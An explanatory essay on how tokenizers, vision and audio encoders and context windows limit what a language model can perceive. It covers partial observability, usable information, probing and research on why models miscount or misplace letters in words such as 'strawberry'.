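# How tokenization and input channels limit which goals a model can perceive and pursue

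## How text, images and sound reach a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of items and repeatedly predicts the next one until it has produced an answer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do agents, in which the model works through a task by calling other programs and taking their results as further input. People give these systems goals in ordinary words, such as "shorten this to 200 characters", "keep the line breaks", "click the green button" or "find out whether the caller is upset". But the network receives lists of numbers rather than characters, colours or tones of voice. Another program or network makes these lists by cutting up the text, picture or recording. What a model can do about a goal therefore depends partly on what information this conversion keeps and in what form.

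### Cutting text into tokens

A program called the tokenizer splits text into pieces called tokens. A token can be as short as one byte (the basic unit of computer storage, enough for one plain English letter) or as long as a whole word. Using only single characters or only whole words would be simpler, but each has drawbacks. Anthropic's *Tokens*, a lesson for users of the company's Claude models, compares the options on the sentence "The tokenizer rocks." One token per character makes 20 tokens, which is slower and takes more computation to process. One per word makes 4, counting the full stop, but the vocabulary then needs an entry for every rare word anybody might type. The compromise is 5 tokens, with "tokenizer" split into "token" and "izer".

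Byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method, is the usual way to produce such pieces. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for translation systems. Those systems typically used a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and handled other words poorly, such as names or German compounds that a human translator works out from their parts. BPE starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring units in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and then repeats the counting and merging.

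Sennrich and colleagues give a short program with a toy corpus of four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Each word starts as separate letters plus an end-of-word mark, shown as a dot in the table below. The program doesn't count pairs that span two words. In the first count, e followed by s, s followed by t, and t followed by the dot each occur nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". The program breaks the tie by taking the pair it counted first.

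| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | "newest" | "widest" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | n e w e s t · | w i d e s t · |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | n e w es t · | w i d es t · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | n e w est · | w i d est · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | n e w est· | w i d est· |

Two further merges join the three letters of "low". To tokenize new text, the tokenizer splits each word into characters and applies the merges it has learned. It can now tokenize "lowest", which appears nowhere in the corpus, as "low" and "est·".

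The program split "lowest" only by counting pairs, although the result looks like grammar. Often the pieces mean nothing to a linguist. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts the French "voudrais" ("would like") into v, oud and rais, according to the University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026), an online guide to tokenization. Tokenizers for current models usually start from bytes instead of letters, so that every text has some encoding, and a rare character becomes a run of single-byte tokens. They also run many more merges, and the same guide lists vocabularies of 100,277 tokens for GPT-4 and 200,019 for GPT-5.

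### One word in several forms

Most of these tokenizers have dropped the end-of-word mark and attach each space to the front of the next word, which saves a token per space. As a result, a word in the middle of a sentence and the same word after an opening quotation mark are different strings with different vocabulary entries. A word can also be in lower case, with an initial capital or in all capitals, each with or without a leading space, which makes six possible forms.

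"Strawberry" became the stock example because older chatbots miscounted its r's. In o200k_base, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, the word with a leading space is a single token, number 101830. Without the space it is three tokens, and in capitals with the space it is four. The blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) shows that OpenAI's earlier tokenizer for GPT-4 splits the word without the space into "str", "aw" and "berry", tokens 496, 675 and 15717.

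The same happens with many common words. In *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, Land and Meister (2026) checked the GPT-4 vocabulary against the 10,000 most frequent English words. The tokenizer stores 3,784 of them whole, in an average of 4.2 forms each, and 771 in all six forms. They also found 5,178 words that are one token in one form and two or more in the other, depending only on whether a space comes first.

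Other companies' tokenizers split words differently. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) lists some examples. Meta's Llama 3 has single tokens for "running" and "Running" but splits "RUNNING" into RUN and NING, and "RuNnInG" into five pieces. Google's Gemma 2 keeps "RUNNING" whole, while its successor Gemma 3 splits it. A person would recognize the four spellings as the same word with different typography, but the model receives a different token sequence for each and has to learn any connection between them.

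### From token numbers to embeddings

Each token has a number that only marks its place in a list. Anthropic points out that tokens 9906 and 9907 are next to each other in the list but otherwise unrelated. The model therefore keeps a table with one row per token, and each row is a long series of numbers called the token's embedding. In models with public weights, 4,096 is a common length for an embedding. In Anthropic's illustration, the text "Hi" becomes token 13347, whose embedding begins 0.12, −0.48, 0.91.

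If the tokenizer turns a text into the numbers t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, and E is the table, the network receives the rows E[t₁], E[t₂], …, E[tₙ] and information about their order, but not the strings themselves. Training sets the values in the rows and tends to give similar rows to tokens that appear in similar surroundings, so "cat" ends up near "kitten" even if their numbers are far apart. But each form of a word has its own row, and only occurrences of that form adjust it. Land and Meister note that the rarer form of a common word can get as little training as a rare word.

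The row is only a starting value. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside computer science, uses the example of the word "bank" in two sentences, one about a river and one about a deposit. Both occurrences start with the same embedding. The network's layers then add information from the surrounding words to each position, and by the end the two lists of numbers are very different.

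None of this loses any text. The documentation of OpenAI's *tiktoken*, the company's tokenizer library, describes the conversion as "reversible and lossless", and anyone can check it. UNC Charlotte's *TokenizationExamples* (2026), a teaching notebook, feeds in the sentence "soooo much rrrracing in Kannapolis this Summer!", gets 13 numbers, decodes them, and has the identical sentence back, surplus letters included. (The four r's at the start of "rrrracing" fall into three tokens: a space with one r, then two r's, then one.)

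Decoding works because the tokenizer holds a list that pairs every number with its string. The network doesn't have this list, only the embedding rows and whatever training has taught it about them. A program with the list can print the letters of "strawberry" from token 101830, but the model doesn't receive those letters as input.

Exact recovery also applies only to the text that reaches the tokenizer, and some systems change the text before then. *ctok*, an unofficial reconstruction of the Claude models' tokenizers from the token counts that Anthropic's service reports, first normalises the text by merging the different ways computers can store the same accented letter. For some models, it also merges variants of quotation marks. If the reconstruction is right, two prompts that differ only in such details can reach the model as the same tokens, and the model could not tell them apart.

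### Images and sound

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. Before an image reaches a language model, software usually rescales it and cuts it into small square patches. In Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, a patch measures 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 values. A second network, the vision encoder, turns each patch into an embedding and combines information across patches, much as a language model does across words. A last step converts these embeddings to the length that the language model uses for its tokens. They then join the text of the question in a single sequence.

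Image patches differ from text tokens in two ways. First, they have no vocabulary. The encoder computes each patch's embedding from its pixels instead of looking it up in a table, so a program can't recover the pixels by looking them up either. How much of the picture survives therefore depends on the rescaling and on what the encoder learned to keep. Second, patches follow a fixed grid, regardless of where the objects are. A figure 16 pixels wide, common in old video games, doesn't fit in a 14-pixel patch, so the model has to piece it together from several.

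Sound can reach a language model by two routes. In the first, a speech recognition program writes a transcript, and the model receives the transcript's tokens like any other text. A warm "Fine" and an angry one may then become the same input. In the second, which resembles the route for images, software cuts the recording into very short stretches, an audio encoder turns them into embeddings, and these enter the sequence directly. This route may preserve pitch, pace and background noise. Users may not be able to tell which route a voice assistant uses.

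### The context window

A model can take into account only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. The window has to hold the instructions, the conversation so far, documents, embeddings from images and sound, and the model's own answer as it writes. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a window of 1,024 tokens, according to *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025). Current models have windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. Anything outside the window has no effect on the answer unless a program puts it back in.

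The limit explains much of the cutting described above. A frame of high-definition video has more than two million pixels. At one token per pixel, it would fill a very large context window by itself, but at one token per patch of 32 by 32 pixels, it takes only about two thousand tokens.

The context window is measured in tokens, so how much text it holds also depends on the tokenizer. The University of New Mexico's guide compares one request for a train ticket to Tokyo in several languages. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the request takes 13 tokens in English, 28 in Russian and 34 in Arabic. At that rate, an Arabic conversation would fill GPT-4's window more than twice as fast as the same conversation in English. GPT-5's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which lowers the count to 14 in Russian and 19 in Arabic and leaves English at 13.

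### Umwelt and sensory ecology

Biologists have long studied what animals can perceive. Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944), a German-speaking biologist from Estonia, used Umwelt, an ordinary German word for "environment", to mean the world as it exists for one particular animal. His best-known example is the female tick. She has no eyes, but her light-sensitive skin guides her to the top of a blade of grass or a bush, where she waits until she smells butyric acid, a substance from the skin glands of mammals, and lets herself fall. If she lands on something warm, she has found a mammal, and she feels for a spot with little hair and bites. She responds only to the mammal's smell, warmth and hair, so she behaves the same way whether it is a deer or a dog, brown or white.

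Sensory ecology studies what information organisms get from their surroundings, how they get it, and what use it is to them. Its usefulness can change, because a signal that has long served an organism well can fail. Many insects lay their eggs in water, which they recognise by the way it polarises light. Solar panels polarise light in the same way, so the insects lay their eggs on the panels, and the young die. Understanding this mistake requires knowing what the insect can tell apart, which we can't learn by examining the panel as humans see it.

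Someone who gives a model a task can see the page or screen and easily assumes that the model can too. It is better to ask which differences in the situation change the model's input, and which of those changes the model has learned to use.

The comparison has limits. Uexküll reserved the term Umwelt for living subjects and opposed the view that organisms are machines, so he would probably have rejected it. *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt* (Feiten, 2022) separates two senses of the term that Uexküll conflated. In the outside sense, an Umwelt is the set of features that an animal's body lets it perceive and act on, which experiments can establish. The inside sense refers to the animal's private experience, which no experiment can reach, even for the tick. Whether a language model has an Umwelt is disputed. Those who say it does generally mean the outside sense, a set of distinctions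 that a system can register, while those who deny it hold, with Uexküll, that an Umwelt needs a living subject for whom things matter. Only the outside sense is useful for questions about tokens and patches, and it implies nothing about whether a model experiences anything.

A tick can't change the senses it evolved, but engineers design a model's input format and can replace it, even with one that feeds in single bytes. Anthropic changed its tokenizer in April 2026, with Claude Opus 4.7. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, quotes the company's estimate that the same text now produces between 1.0 and 1.35 times as many tokens. According to *ctok*, "hello" was one token for the Claude models before that change and is two, "h" and "ello", for Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. However, engineers can make this choice only when they train a new model. Anthropic's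 lesson describes a finished model as "locked to a tokenizer", because the rows of its embedding table have meaning only for the vocabulary it learned with.

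## When a goal depends on something the input does not show

A company might ask a language model to transfer upset callers to a human and handle the rest itself. If the model receives the calls as transcripts, a warm "Fine" and an angry one can appear as the same text, even though the company wants a different response to each. Researchers who study decision-making call this partial observability. Their results help identify when a hidden feature makes a goal impossible to achieve and when an agent can still achieve it.

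### States, observations and policies

A state is a complete description of a situation at one moment, including everything that matters to the task, such as the caller's mood. The agent receives only an observation, obs(s), which the observation function obs assigns to the state s. The history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. A policy gives each available action a probability that depends on the history. A world is fully observable if every state has its own observation, and partially observable if at least two states share one. Such a model is usually called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

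For a language model, the observations are the tokens and embeddings in its context window, and the actions are the tokens it writes, including those that call other programs. Training produces the policy, which assigns a probability to every possible next token for each history. The state includes whatever the tokenizer, transcription program or image rescaling left out.

### The argument

The argument that a hidden feature can defeat a goal has three premises:

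1. A policy's choice depends only on the history.
2. Two situations with the same history therefore get the same behaviour, or the same probabilities if the policy chooses at random.
3. The goal requires different acts in the two situations, and no act is right in both.

No policy can therefore meet the goal reliably in both situations. Let p be the probability that the model hands over a caller whose whole transcript is "Fine", and q the probability that it keeps the caller. It can't do both, so p + q is at most 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or less. If a share w of these callers are upset, the model is right in a fraction wp + (1 − w)q of cases, which can't exceed the larger of w and 1 − w.

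The limit on average accuracy can be high. If 5% of these callers are upset, a model that never hands anyone over is right 95% of the time but wrong about every caller the instruction was meant to help. A more capable model can't raise the limit, because the input doesn't show who is upset.

### Which observations a goal needs

In *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024) take the designer's perspective and ask which observations an agent needs for a given goal. One of their examples is a three-by-three grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. The agent starts at random on one of the other eight squares and moves one square at a time. Moving into a wall uses up a step and leaves the agent where it was. A sensor on a square lets the agent detect when it is there, and all squares without sensors look alike.

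With a sensor on every square, the agent needs 2.25 steps on average. It does just as well with two sensors if they are on the two squares above the goal. The agent goes down when a sensor detects it and right otherwise. It can't tell the other six squares apart, but going right is optimal on all of them.

Two sensors at the top middle and top right do worse. The square just above the goal now looks the same as the squares in the bottom row, although the agent should go down from the first and right from the others. Konsta and colleagues give 2.75 steps as the best possible average, but an agent with memory can average 2.5. As long as neither sensor detects it, the agent goes right, then down, then right again. This wastes one step if it starts just above the goal and one if it starts in the bottom left corner, which raises the total over the eight starting squares from 18 steps to 20.

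An agent's observations need to distinguish two situations only if they call for different actions. Konsta and colleagues use this to choose observations for agents that follow a fixed rule and have no memory. They find a best rule that uses as few different actions as possible, then give the same label to all squares where the rule chooses the same action. Two labels are enough for a 24-by-24 grid, and four are enough for a maze with ten squares besides the goal.

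The other main example is a line of five positions with the goal in the middle. The agent starts at random on one of the other four and tries to move left or right, but each attempt succeeds only half the time. The table compares what the agent can observe.

| What the agent observes | How it chooses | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Its exact position | Fixed rule | 3 |
| Which side of the goal it is on | Fixed rule | 3 |
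| How far it is from the goal | Uses its memory | about 4.74 |
| How far it is from the goal | At random, without memory | 10 |
| How far it is from the goal | Fixed rule, without memory | Never arrives from some positions |

(For full sight the paper prints 4 steps, which is the figure for its line of seven positions. On five positions the four starts take 4, 2, 2 and 4 steps, an average of 3.)

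The side and the distance each have two possible labels, and observing either one halves the number of possible starting positions. But only the side determines the right move. An agent that observes only the distance has as much information about its position as one that observes only the side, but it can't tell which move is right.

The random agent's average of 10 steps comes from two equations. Let n be the average number of steps to the goal from a position next to it, and f the average from an end of the line. The agent picks the correct direction half the time and then moves half the time, so leaving an end takes 4 steps on average, and f = 4 + n. Leaving a position next to the goal takes 2 steps on average, and half of those moves lead to the end, so n = 2 + f/2. Solving the equations gives n = 8 and f = 12, which average to 10.

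Memory helps because the agent can use each move to work out where it is. An agent next to the goal can keep trying to go right. When it moves, it either reaches the goal or ends up farther away, which tells it that it started on the right-hand side. This strategy takes 4 steps on average. An agent at an end should try right and left in turn until it moves, which takes 5.5 steps on average. The average of the two is 4.75, and the program that Konsta and colleagues used gave the approximate value in the table.

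Finding the best observations is much harder in general than in these examples. Konsta and colleagues prove that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every world, whether some assignment of a limited number of labels lets an agent stay within a given average cost. They show that such an algorithm could also be used to decide whether some policy stays within a given cost in a given partially observable world, a problem that earlier work had shown to be undecidable.

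Much of the difficulty comes from memory. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable Finite-Memory Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that the best policy may need an infinite amount of it. If the agent follows fixed rules without memory, choosing the labels becomes decidable but NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. In *Sensor Synthesis for POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, Chatterjee, Chmelík and Topcu (2018) found the same complexity for choosing extra sensors that let an agent with a small memory reach its goal with probability 1. Konsta and colleagues' solver found two suitable labels for the 24-by-24 grid in 20 seconds but timed out after 15 minutes on a 25-by-25 grid.

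### Objections to the premises

The three premises are less secure than they look, and each objection removes some cases from the argument's reach.

Hidden features often leave traces. Angry callers may repeat themselves or answer in single words, and a transcript preserves both. *The Observer World* (2026) describes a similar problem in cryptography. An attacker who sees only part of a secret can't work out the rest from that part, but may learn it through a side channel, such as the time or electric power that the defending computer uses. The paper treats the side channel as a second observation. If we treat cues the same way, two calls that differ in any visible cue have different histories, so the argument doesn't apply to them, though it still applies to calls without the cue. A model that relies on a cue is in effect pursuing a substitute goal, and it fails when the cue and the feature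 no longer occur together, like the insects that lay their eggs on solar panels.

A model can know a great deal about how the world works in general and still be unable to tell which case it is facing. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) seems to support the first part of this claim. It proves that if an agent does nearly as well as possible on a wide enough range of goals, its choices reveal how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, even if all the states look the same to it. But such general knowledge does not make up for what the input leaves out. For example, a model can have learned that 5% of callers who say "Fine" are upset without any means of telling which ones.

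Memory is a stronger objection, since it cut the cost on the line by more than half. The argument covers memory because it applies to histories rather than single observations, since two positions that look alike now may have looked different earlier. A language model's history, though, is only what remains in its context window. If two long calls differed only in their opening minutes, the model can't tell them apart once those minutes have dropped out of the window.

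An agent can also act to find out more. The model could ask the caller whether something is wrong, just as the agent on the line learns which side it is on by moving. This works if the act leads to different observations in the two situations and comes before the choice that depends on them. Asking may not help with an angry but polite caller, who may say no just as a calm one would. Finding out also usually takes extra steps. On the line, even the best policy takes more than one and a half times as many steps as an agent that can see which side it is on.

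Finally, an agent can succeed without detecting what its goal depends on. Cifuentes describes a world with three states, two of which look alike. To reach the third, the agent must take one action in the first state and another in the second. An agent that follows a fixed rule without memory takes the same action in both and never arrives, while one that acts at random eventually arrives with probability 1. The random agent also behaves the same way in both states, so the premise about histories holds. But the premise about the goal fails, because the goal only requires the agent to take the right action in each state at some point, which random choices will do given enough time.

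Cifuentes adds that acting at random is good enough only because delay carries no penalty in this setting, and that an agent can achieve a goal "without realizing it". Similarly, if the company cared only that no upset caller stays with the machine, the model could hand over every caller. The hidden feature matters because the company also wants to avoid needless handovers.

### Who judges whether the goal is met

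Whether a feature can hide success depends on how the goal is defined. In reinforcement learning, an agent is trained with rewards that represent the goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes subjective goals, which are preferences among the agent's own histories, from objective goals, which are preferences of a designer who may observe more than the agent. "End the call with the word 'resolved' in the transcript" can be a subjective goal. Two calls with the same history then either both succeed or both fail, so nothing about success is hidden from the agent. "Resolve the caller's problem" is an objective goal, and the argument applies only to objective goals.

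An agent that works towards an objective goal has to estimate whether it has succeeded. Murphy (2026), in *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL*, describes agents that choose their own goals and decide when to declare one finished. Earlier work on such agents assumed that they could observe the state. Murphy replaces the state with an internal summary of the history and adds a model that computes, from this summary, the latest action and the new observation, a number σ between 0 and 1 for how far the goal is met. When the agent declares the goal finished, its internal reward is

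σ · r + (1 − σ) · r_min

where r is the ordinary reward and r_min is a penalty for stopping wrongly. With r = 1 and r_min = −10, stopping at σ = 0.95 gives 0.45, while stopping at σ = 0.8 gives −1.2. The agent thus has a reason to wait until the evidence is good.

This doesn't recover a feature that the history lacks. Two situations with the same history produce the same σ, and so the same decision to stop or go on. Training σ also requires some independent indication of whether the goal was met, because training σ to match its own output would teach the agent nothing. Murphy lists four sources: a label from the environment, an observable certificate, hindsight, and a calculation of how probable each state is given the history. Without any such source, σ has to be trained on weaker or indirect signals.

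A narrower conclusion holds despite all of these objections. Suppose an agent receives the same inputs in two situations, whatever it does, until it is too late to act, and no single course of action succeeds in both. Then every policy fails at least half the time in one of them.

### Absent, implicit and unused features

The conclusion holds only if the inputs are identical. In many failures that look like blindness, the inputs do differ, so it helps to separate three cases.

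A feature is absent if it differs between two situations that give the model the same input. Formally, there are situations s and s′ with F(s) ≠ F(s′) but equal histories, h = h′. For example, a transcript can show the same "Fine" for different tones of voice. To test whether a feature is absent, one can construct two situations that differ in it, run both through the same conversion, and compare the resulting numbers, without using the model's answers. A feature can be absent in one pair of situations and present in another. For instance, a transcript that reads "I'm furious" leaves little doubt about the caller's mood.

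An implicit feature is one that the input determines but that the model must compute or recall before using. Here F(s) = g(h) for some function g, across all the situations in question. For example, the text "2701" determines that the number is not prime (it is 37 × 73), but no token marks it as composite. The number of r's in "strawberry" is also implicit, because the token numbers and the tokenizer's fixed list determine it. The test for an implicit feature is whether a program given exactly what the model receives, plus any fixed facts such as the tokenizer's list, can always work out the feature. If it can and the model answers wrongly, the cause isn't missing input.

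A feature is unused if it can be read from the model's internal activity but has no effect on the model's answer. For example, a vision model's activity might show which side of a drawn ring has a gap, while the model gives the same answer for both sides. To test for an unused feature, an experimenter first trains a probe, a small classifier, on the internal activity to check whether the feature can be read there. The experimenter then changes only the part of the activity that carries the feature and checks whether the answer changes.

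The argument about hidden features applies only to features absent from the input. If F(s) = g(h), two situations that differ in F must also differ in h, because g gives only one result for each history. The model then receives different inputs, so the argument doesn't rule out different responses. The same holds for unused features. A network without randomness produces identical activity from identical inputs, so if its activity differs between two situations, its inputs must differ too.

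Explaining why a model misses an implicit feature requires a further premise about computation or training, either that the network can't compute g in the steps it has or that it never learned to. For an unused feature, we have to explain why training left the answer independent of information that was already there. Only a change of input can supply an absent feature, but more training, a calculator or a chance to write reasoning tokens before answering may be enough for an implicit one.

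### Usable information

Mutual information, the standard mathematical measure of information, doesn't distinguish an implicit feature from one written out in plain words. The measure goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and it is the amount by which an input X reduces uncertainty about a feature Y for an ideal observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages. An encrypted message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it.

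Their alternative specifies who is doing the predicting. Let V be a family of predictors, such as all the classifiers of a certain type. Each predictor f takes an input x and gives every possible value y of the feature a probability f[x](y). Its penalty is −log f[x](y) for the true value, which is 0 if it was certain and right and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 bit if it gave the truth a probability of one half. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that predictors in V can achieve with the input, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest without it. The usable information is the difference:

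I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

For example, suppose the input is two bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the feature is whether they differ. Let V consist of linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and turn the sum into a probability. The best such a classifier can do is answer one half every time, which gives a penalty of 1 bit, the same as without the input. The usable information is therefore zero, although the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum. If the product of the two bits is added to the input as a third number, the weighted sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they don't, so the usable information rises to 1 bit.

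Xu and colleagues conclude that computation can create usable information, and describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing an input cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. This seems the better description, since the theorem is about mutual information and still holds for it. It also avoids implying that computation can recover a feature that is absent from the input. If an input is statistically independent of a feature, so is anything computed from that input, and Xu and colleagues prove that the usable information about the feature is then zero for every family of predictors. For example, a model cannot work out a speaker's tone by reasoning about a transcript if the tone left no trace in it.

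Between these extremes, how much can be learned from an input depends on the observer. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that language models learn English text better in its normal order than in reverse, although both orders contain the same information in Shannon's sense. They also discuss pseudorandom generators, short programs whose output looks random to any observer with realistic computing power who lacks the starting value. The output follows a simple rule, but nobody can find that rule from the output in practice. A feature can therefore be implicit in an input even when observers cannot extract it in practice. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper on AI in physics, likewise distinguishes what is present in data from what an observer with limited computing power can extract.

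Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity, a measure of how much structure such an observer can learn from data. It isn't tied to any particular task. The measure of Xu and colleagues is better suited to judging whether a model can act on a given feature, because it is defined for a specific feature. It still gives only an upper limit for any one model, since H_V(Y | X) refers to the best predictors in the family and training may have produced a worse one. A model can thus miss an implicit feature because no network of its kind could compute it, or because training didn't produce one that does.

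### What a probe can establish

By the same definitions, if a probe predicts a feature better than chance on new examples, the model's internal activity contains information about the feature that classifiers of the probe's type can use. But the model's later layers, which produce its answer, compute a different function and may not use this information.

Suppose the activity in some layer consists of two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the later layers compute the answer from z₁ alone. If z₂ is 1 for upset callers and 0 for the others, a probe can identify the upset callers without error, but changing z₂ to any other number would not change the answer.

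A powerful probe can even succeed at something the model never worked out. If the model's activity merely repeats the two bits from the example above, a probe with its own hidden layer can learn to compute whether they differ. One safeguard is to measure how much information the activity adds beyond a simpler source, such as the original embeddings. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes such a measure, usable conditional information, which counts only what a predictor gains beyond a second variable.

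A failed probe is not conclusive either. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* points out that activity can contain a lot of information about a feature in a form too complicated for a given predictor to use much of it. A linear probe would not find the feature in the two repeated bits, although later layers could compute it from them.

Changing the activity and seeing whether the answer changes gives more direct evidence of use, but it can also mislead. An edit meant to change one feature may disturb others, or produce activity that no real input would cause, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the model normally relies on the feature. If the answer stays the same, the model may have a second copy of the information that the edit didn't change.

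## What a model knows about the letters inside its tokens

The letters of a word such as "strawberry" are implicit in its tokens, not absent from the input. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, shows how little a model would need to know about each token to count letters exactly. If decoding simply joins the tokens' strings end to end, the number of times a letter a occurs in a text is the sum of its counts in the tokens z₁ to zₙ:

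#a(text) = #a(z₁) + #a(z₂) + … + #a(zₙ)

This holds because every occurrence of a plain English letter lies inside exactly one token. For example, the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" contain one, zero and two r's, so "strawberry" has three. Because a vocabulary is finite, a finite table could list how often each letter occurs in each token. For GPT-5's 200,019 tokens and the 26 lower-case letters, the table would have about 5.2 million entries, most of them zero. A model that had learned the table and could add would not need to receive the letters one by one to count them.

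Boman's argument is about what is possible, though, and includes no experiments, so it doesn't show that any trained model has learned such a table.

Answering questions about position requires more than the table. Counting from 0, the last r in "strawberry" is at position 8. To compute this from the three tokens, a model has to find the last token that contains an r, retrieve the position of the last r within "berry", which is 3, and add the lengths of "str" and "aw". If the whole word is one token, the model needs the order of all ten letters.

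### How models spell

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested where four models with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers set in training) store their knowledge of a token's letters. They used only lowercase words and word fragments of at least five letters that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. After three examples such as "hello : h e l l o", the model had to spell a new token. Meta's LLaMA3-8B spelled 94% of the tokens correctly, and Amber, the weakest model, spelled 59%. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time and did worse on later letters.

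A token's spelling is the same in every context, so the obvious place to store it is the token's embedding. Hiraoka and Inui trained probes to predict each of a token's first five letters from its embedding. They used small neural networks because a linear probe had failed to find the letters at all. For the three models with large vocabularies, the probe found the first letter more than 80% of the time, but its accuracy fell with each later position, much faster than the models' own spelling accuracy did. For Amber, even the first letter was hard to predict.

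The rest of the spelling comes from later layers. Hiraoka and Inui also probed the model's activity just before it wrote each letter. For example, after writing "t o" for "token", the model should write "k" next. Probes of the early layers were partly accurate, and in most of the models accuracy then dropped before rising sharply at what the paper calls a "breakthrough" layer. In LLaMA3-8B this layer is a little less than halfway through the network. By the last layers the probes were almost always right, which is expected because the activity there has to reflect the letter the model is about to write. But the later letters were hard to read before the breakthrough, which suggests that the models work out much of a spelling while they write it. This may explain why, in earlier research, models that could spell a word in full often couldn't name the letter at a given position.

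Spelling can also fail for particular tokens. In GPT-4o's vocabulary, "riedenheit" is a single token. It is the end of the German word Zufriedenheit ("contentment") and hardly ever appears alone. ChatGPT could use the token, and when a user asked it to spell "riedenheit" and said that it meant peace, ChatGPT spelled out the whole word Zufriedenheit. But ChatGPT often misspelled the fragment or took it for a typo, and couldn't reverse its letters. It also couldn't reverse "umpulan" or the Romanian word "milioane" ("millions").

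ChatGPT spelled the fragment correctly after small changes to the request. Capitalizing the R split it into three tokens. Removing the quotation marks put a space directly before the word, which split it into "r", "ieden" and "heit". One differently worded question worked even with the single token. These were a few informal trials, so they can't give an error rate. Still, the string's division into tokens changed while its length and meaning stayed the same, and few larger studies of letter errors make that comparison.

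### Correct counts that do not reach the answer

A model can also hold a correct count internally and still give a wrong answer. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, gave small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models (2 to 9 billion parameters) sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. The correct answers to the 10,000 items were split equally among one, two and three, and most of the models did little better than the one-third accuracy expected from guessing. The basic Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

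Linear probes did much better, reading the correct count at the last token of the word more than 80% of the time in most layers, including for words the model went on to miscount. This is consistent with what Hiraoka and Inui found about embeddings, because a model can represent that a token contains two e's without representing where they are. Probe accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information seems to be lost before that point.

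Datta and colleagues go further and argue that the last layers suppress the right answer. They applied the model's final output step to the activity of earlier layers to see which answer the model would have given at each stage. In one Qwen model, the last layer raised the probability of the habitual "1" by about 30%. However, they measured this only on questions the model got wrong, where the wrong answer must have been favoured by the end. A strong habit of answering "1" would therefore look much the same as suppression.

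The researchers also copied activity from one prompt into another to see which parts of the network affected the answer. Some parts pushed the answer away from the correct count, which gives some support to the idea of suppression. But a clean test of whether the model leaves the count unused would change only the count, and the copied activity carried other information too. Still, the experiments show that a wrong count is poor evidence that a model has no information about the letters.

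### Counting letters and locating them

*CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) is the largest test of models on questions about letters. It draws on 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a collection of ordinary text, and programs can generate the questions and check the answers. Uzan and Pinter asked seven models four kinds of question and told them to reply with only a number, which ruled out spelling the word first.

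The table gives the average accuracy of the seven models and the accuracy of GPT-4o, the best of them. Each of the last three columns gives the correlation, from −1 to 1, between correct answers and one property of the word, averaged over the models. A negative number means accuracy fell as the property increased.

| Question | Average accuracy | GPT-4o | Word length | Number of tokens | Length of the token with the letter |
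|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a given letter occur? | 77.3% | 89.5% | −0.21 | −0.05 | |
| How many different letters are there? | 48.0% | 65.5% | −0.38 | −0.14 | |
| Where does a letter first occur? | 43.6% | 64.7% | −0.19 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Where does a letter last occur? | 32.4% | 63.1% | −0.19 | −0.04 | −0.15 |

The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the pattern is still useful. The number of tokens in a word was almost unrelated to whether a model counted a letter correctly. The number of times the letter occurred mattered more, with an average correlation of −0.31, so models made more mistakes on letters that occurred several times.

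Accuracy on questions about a letter's position was lower when the letter was inside a long token. For GPT-4o, token length correlated with accuracy more strongly than any other property Uzan and Pinter measured, at −0.25 for questions about the letter's first occurrence and −0.26 for its last. Word length could explain some of this, since long tokens occur only in long words, but its correlations with GPT-4o's accuracy were weaker (−0.14 and −0.18), which suggests that the token itself matters. None of these correlations is large, and the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation in right and wrong answers.

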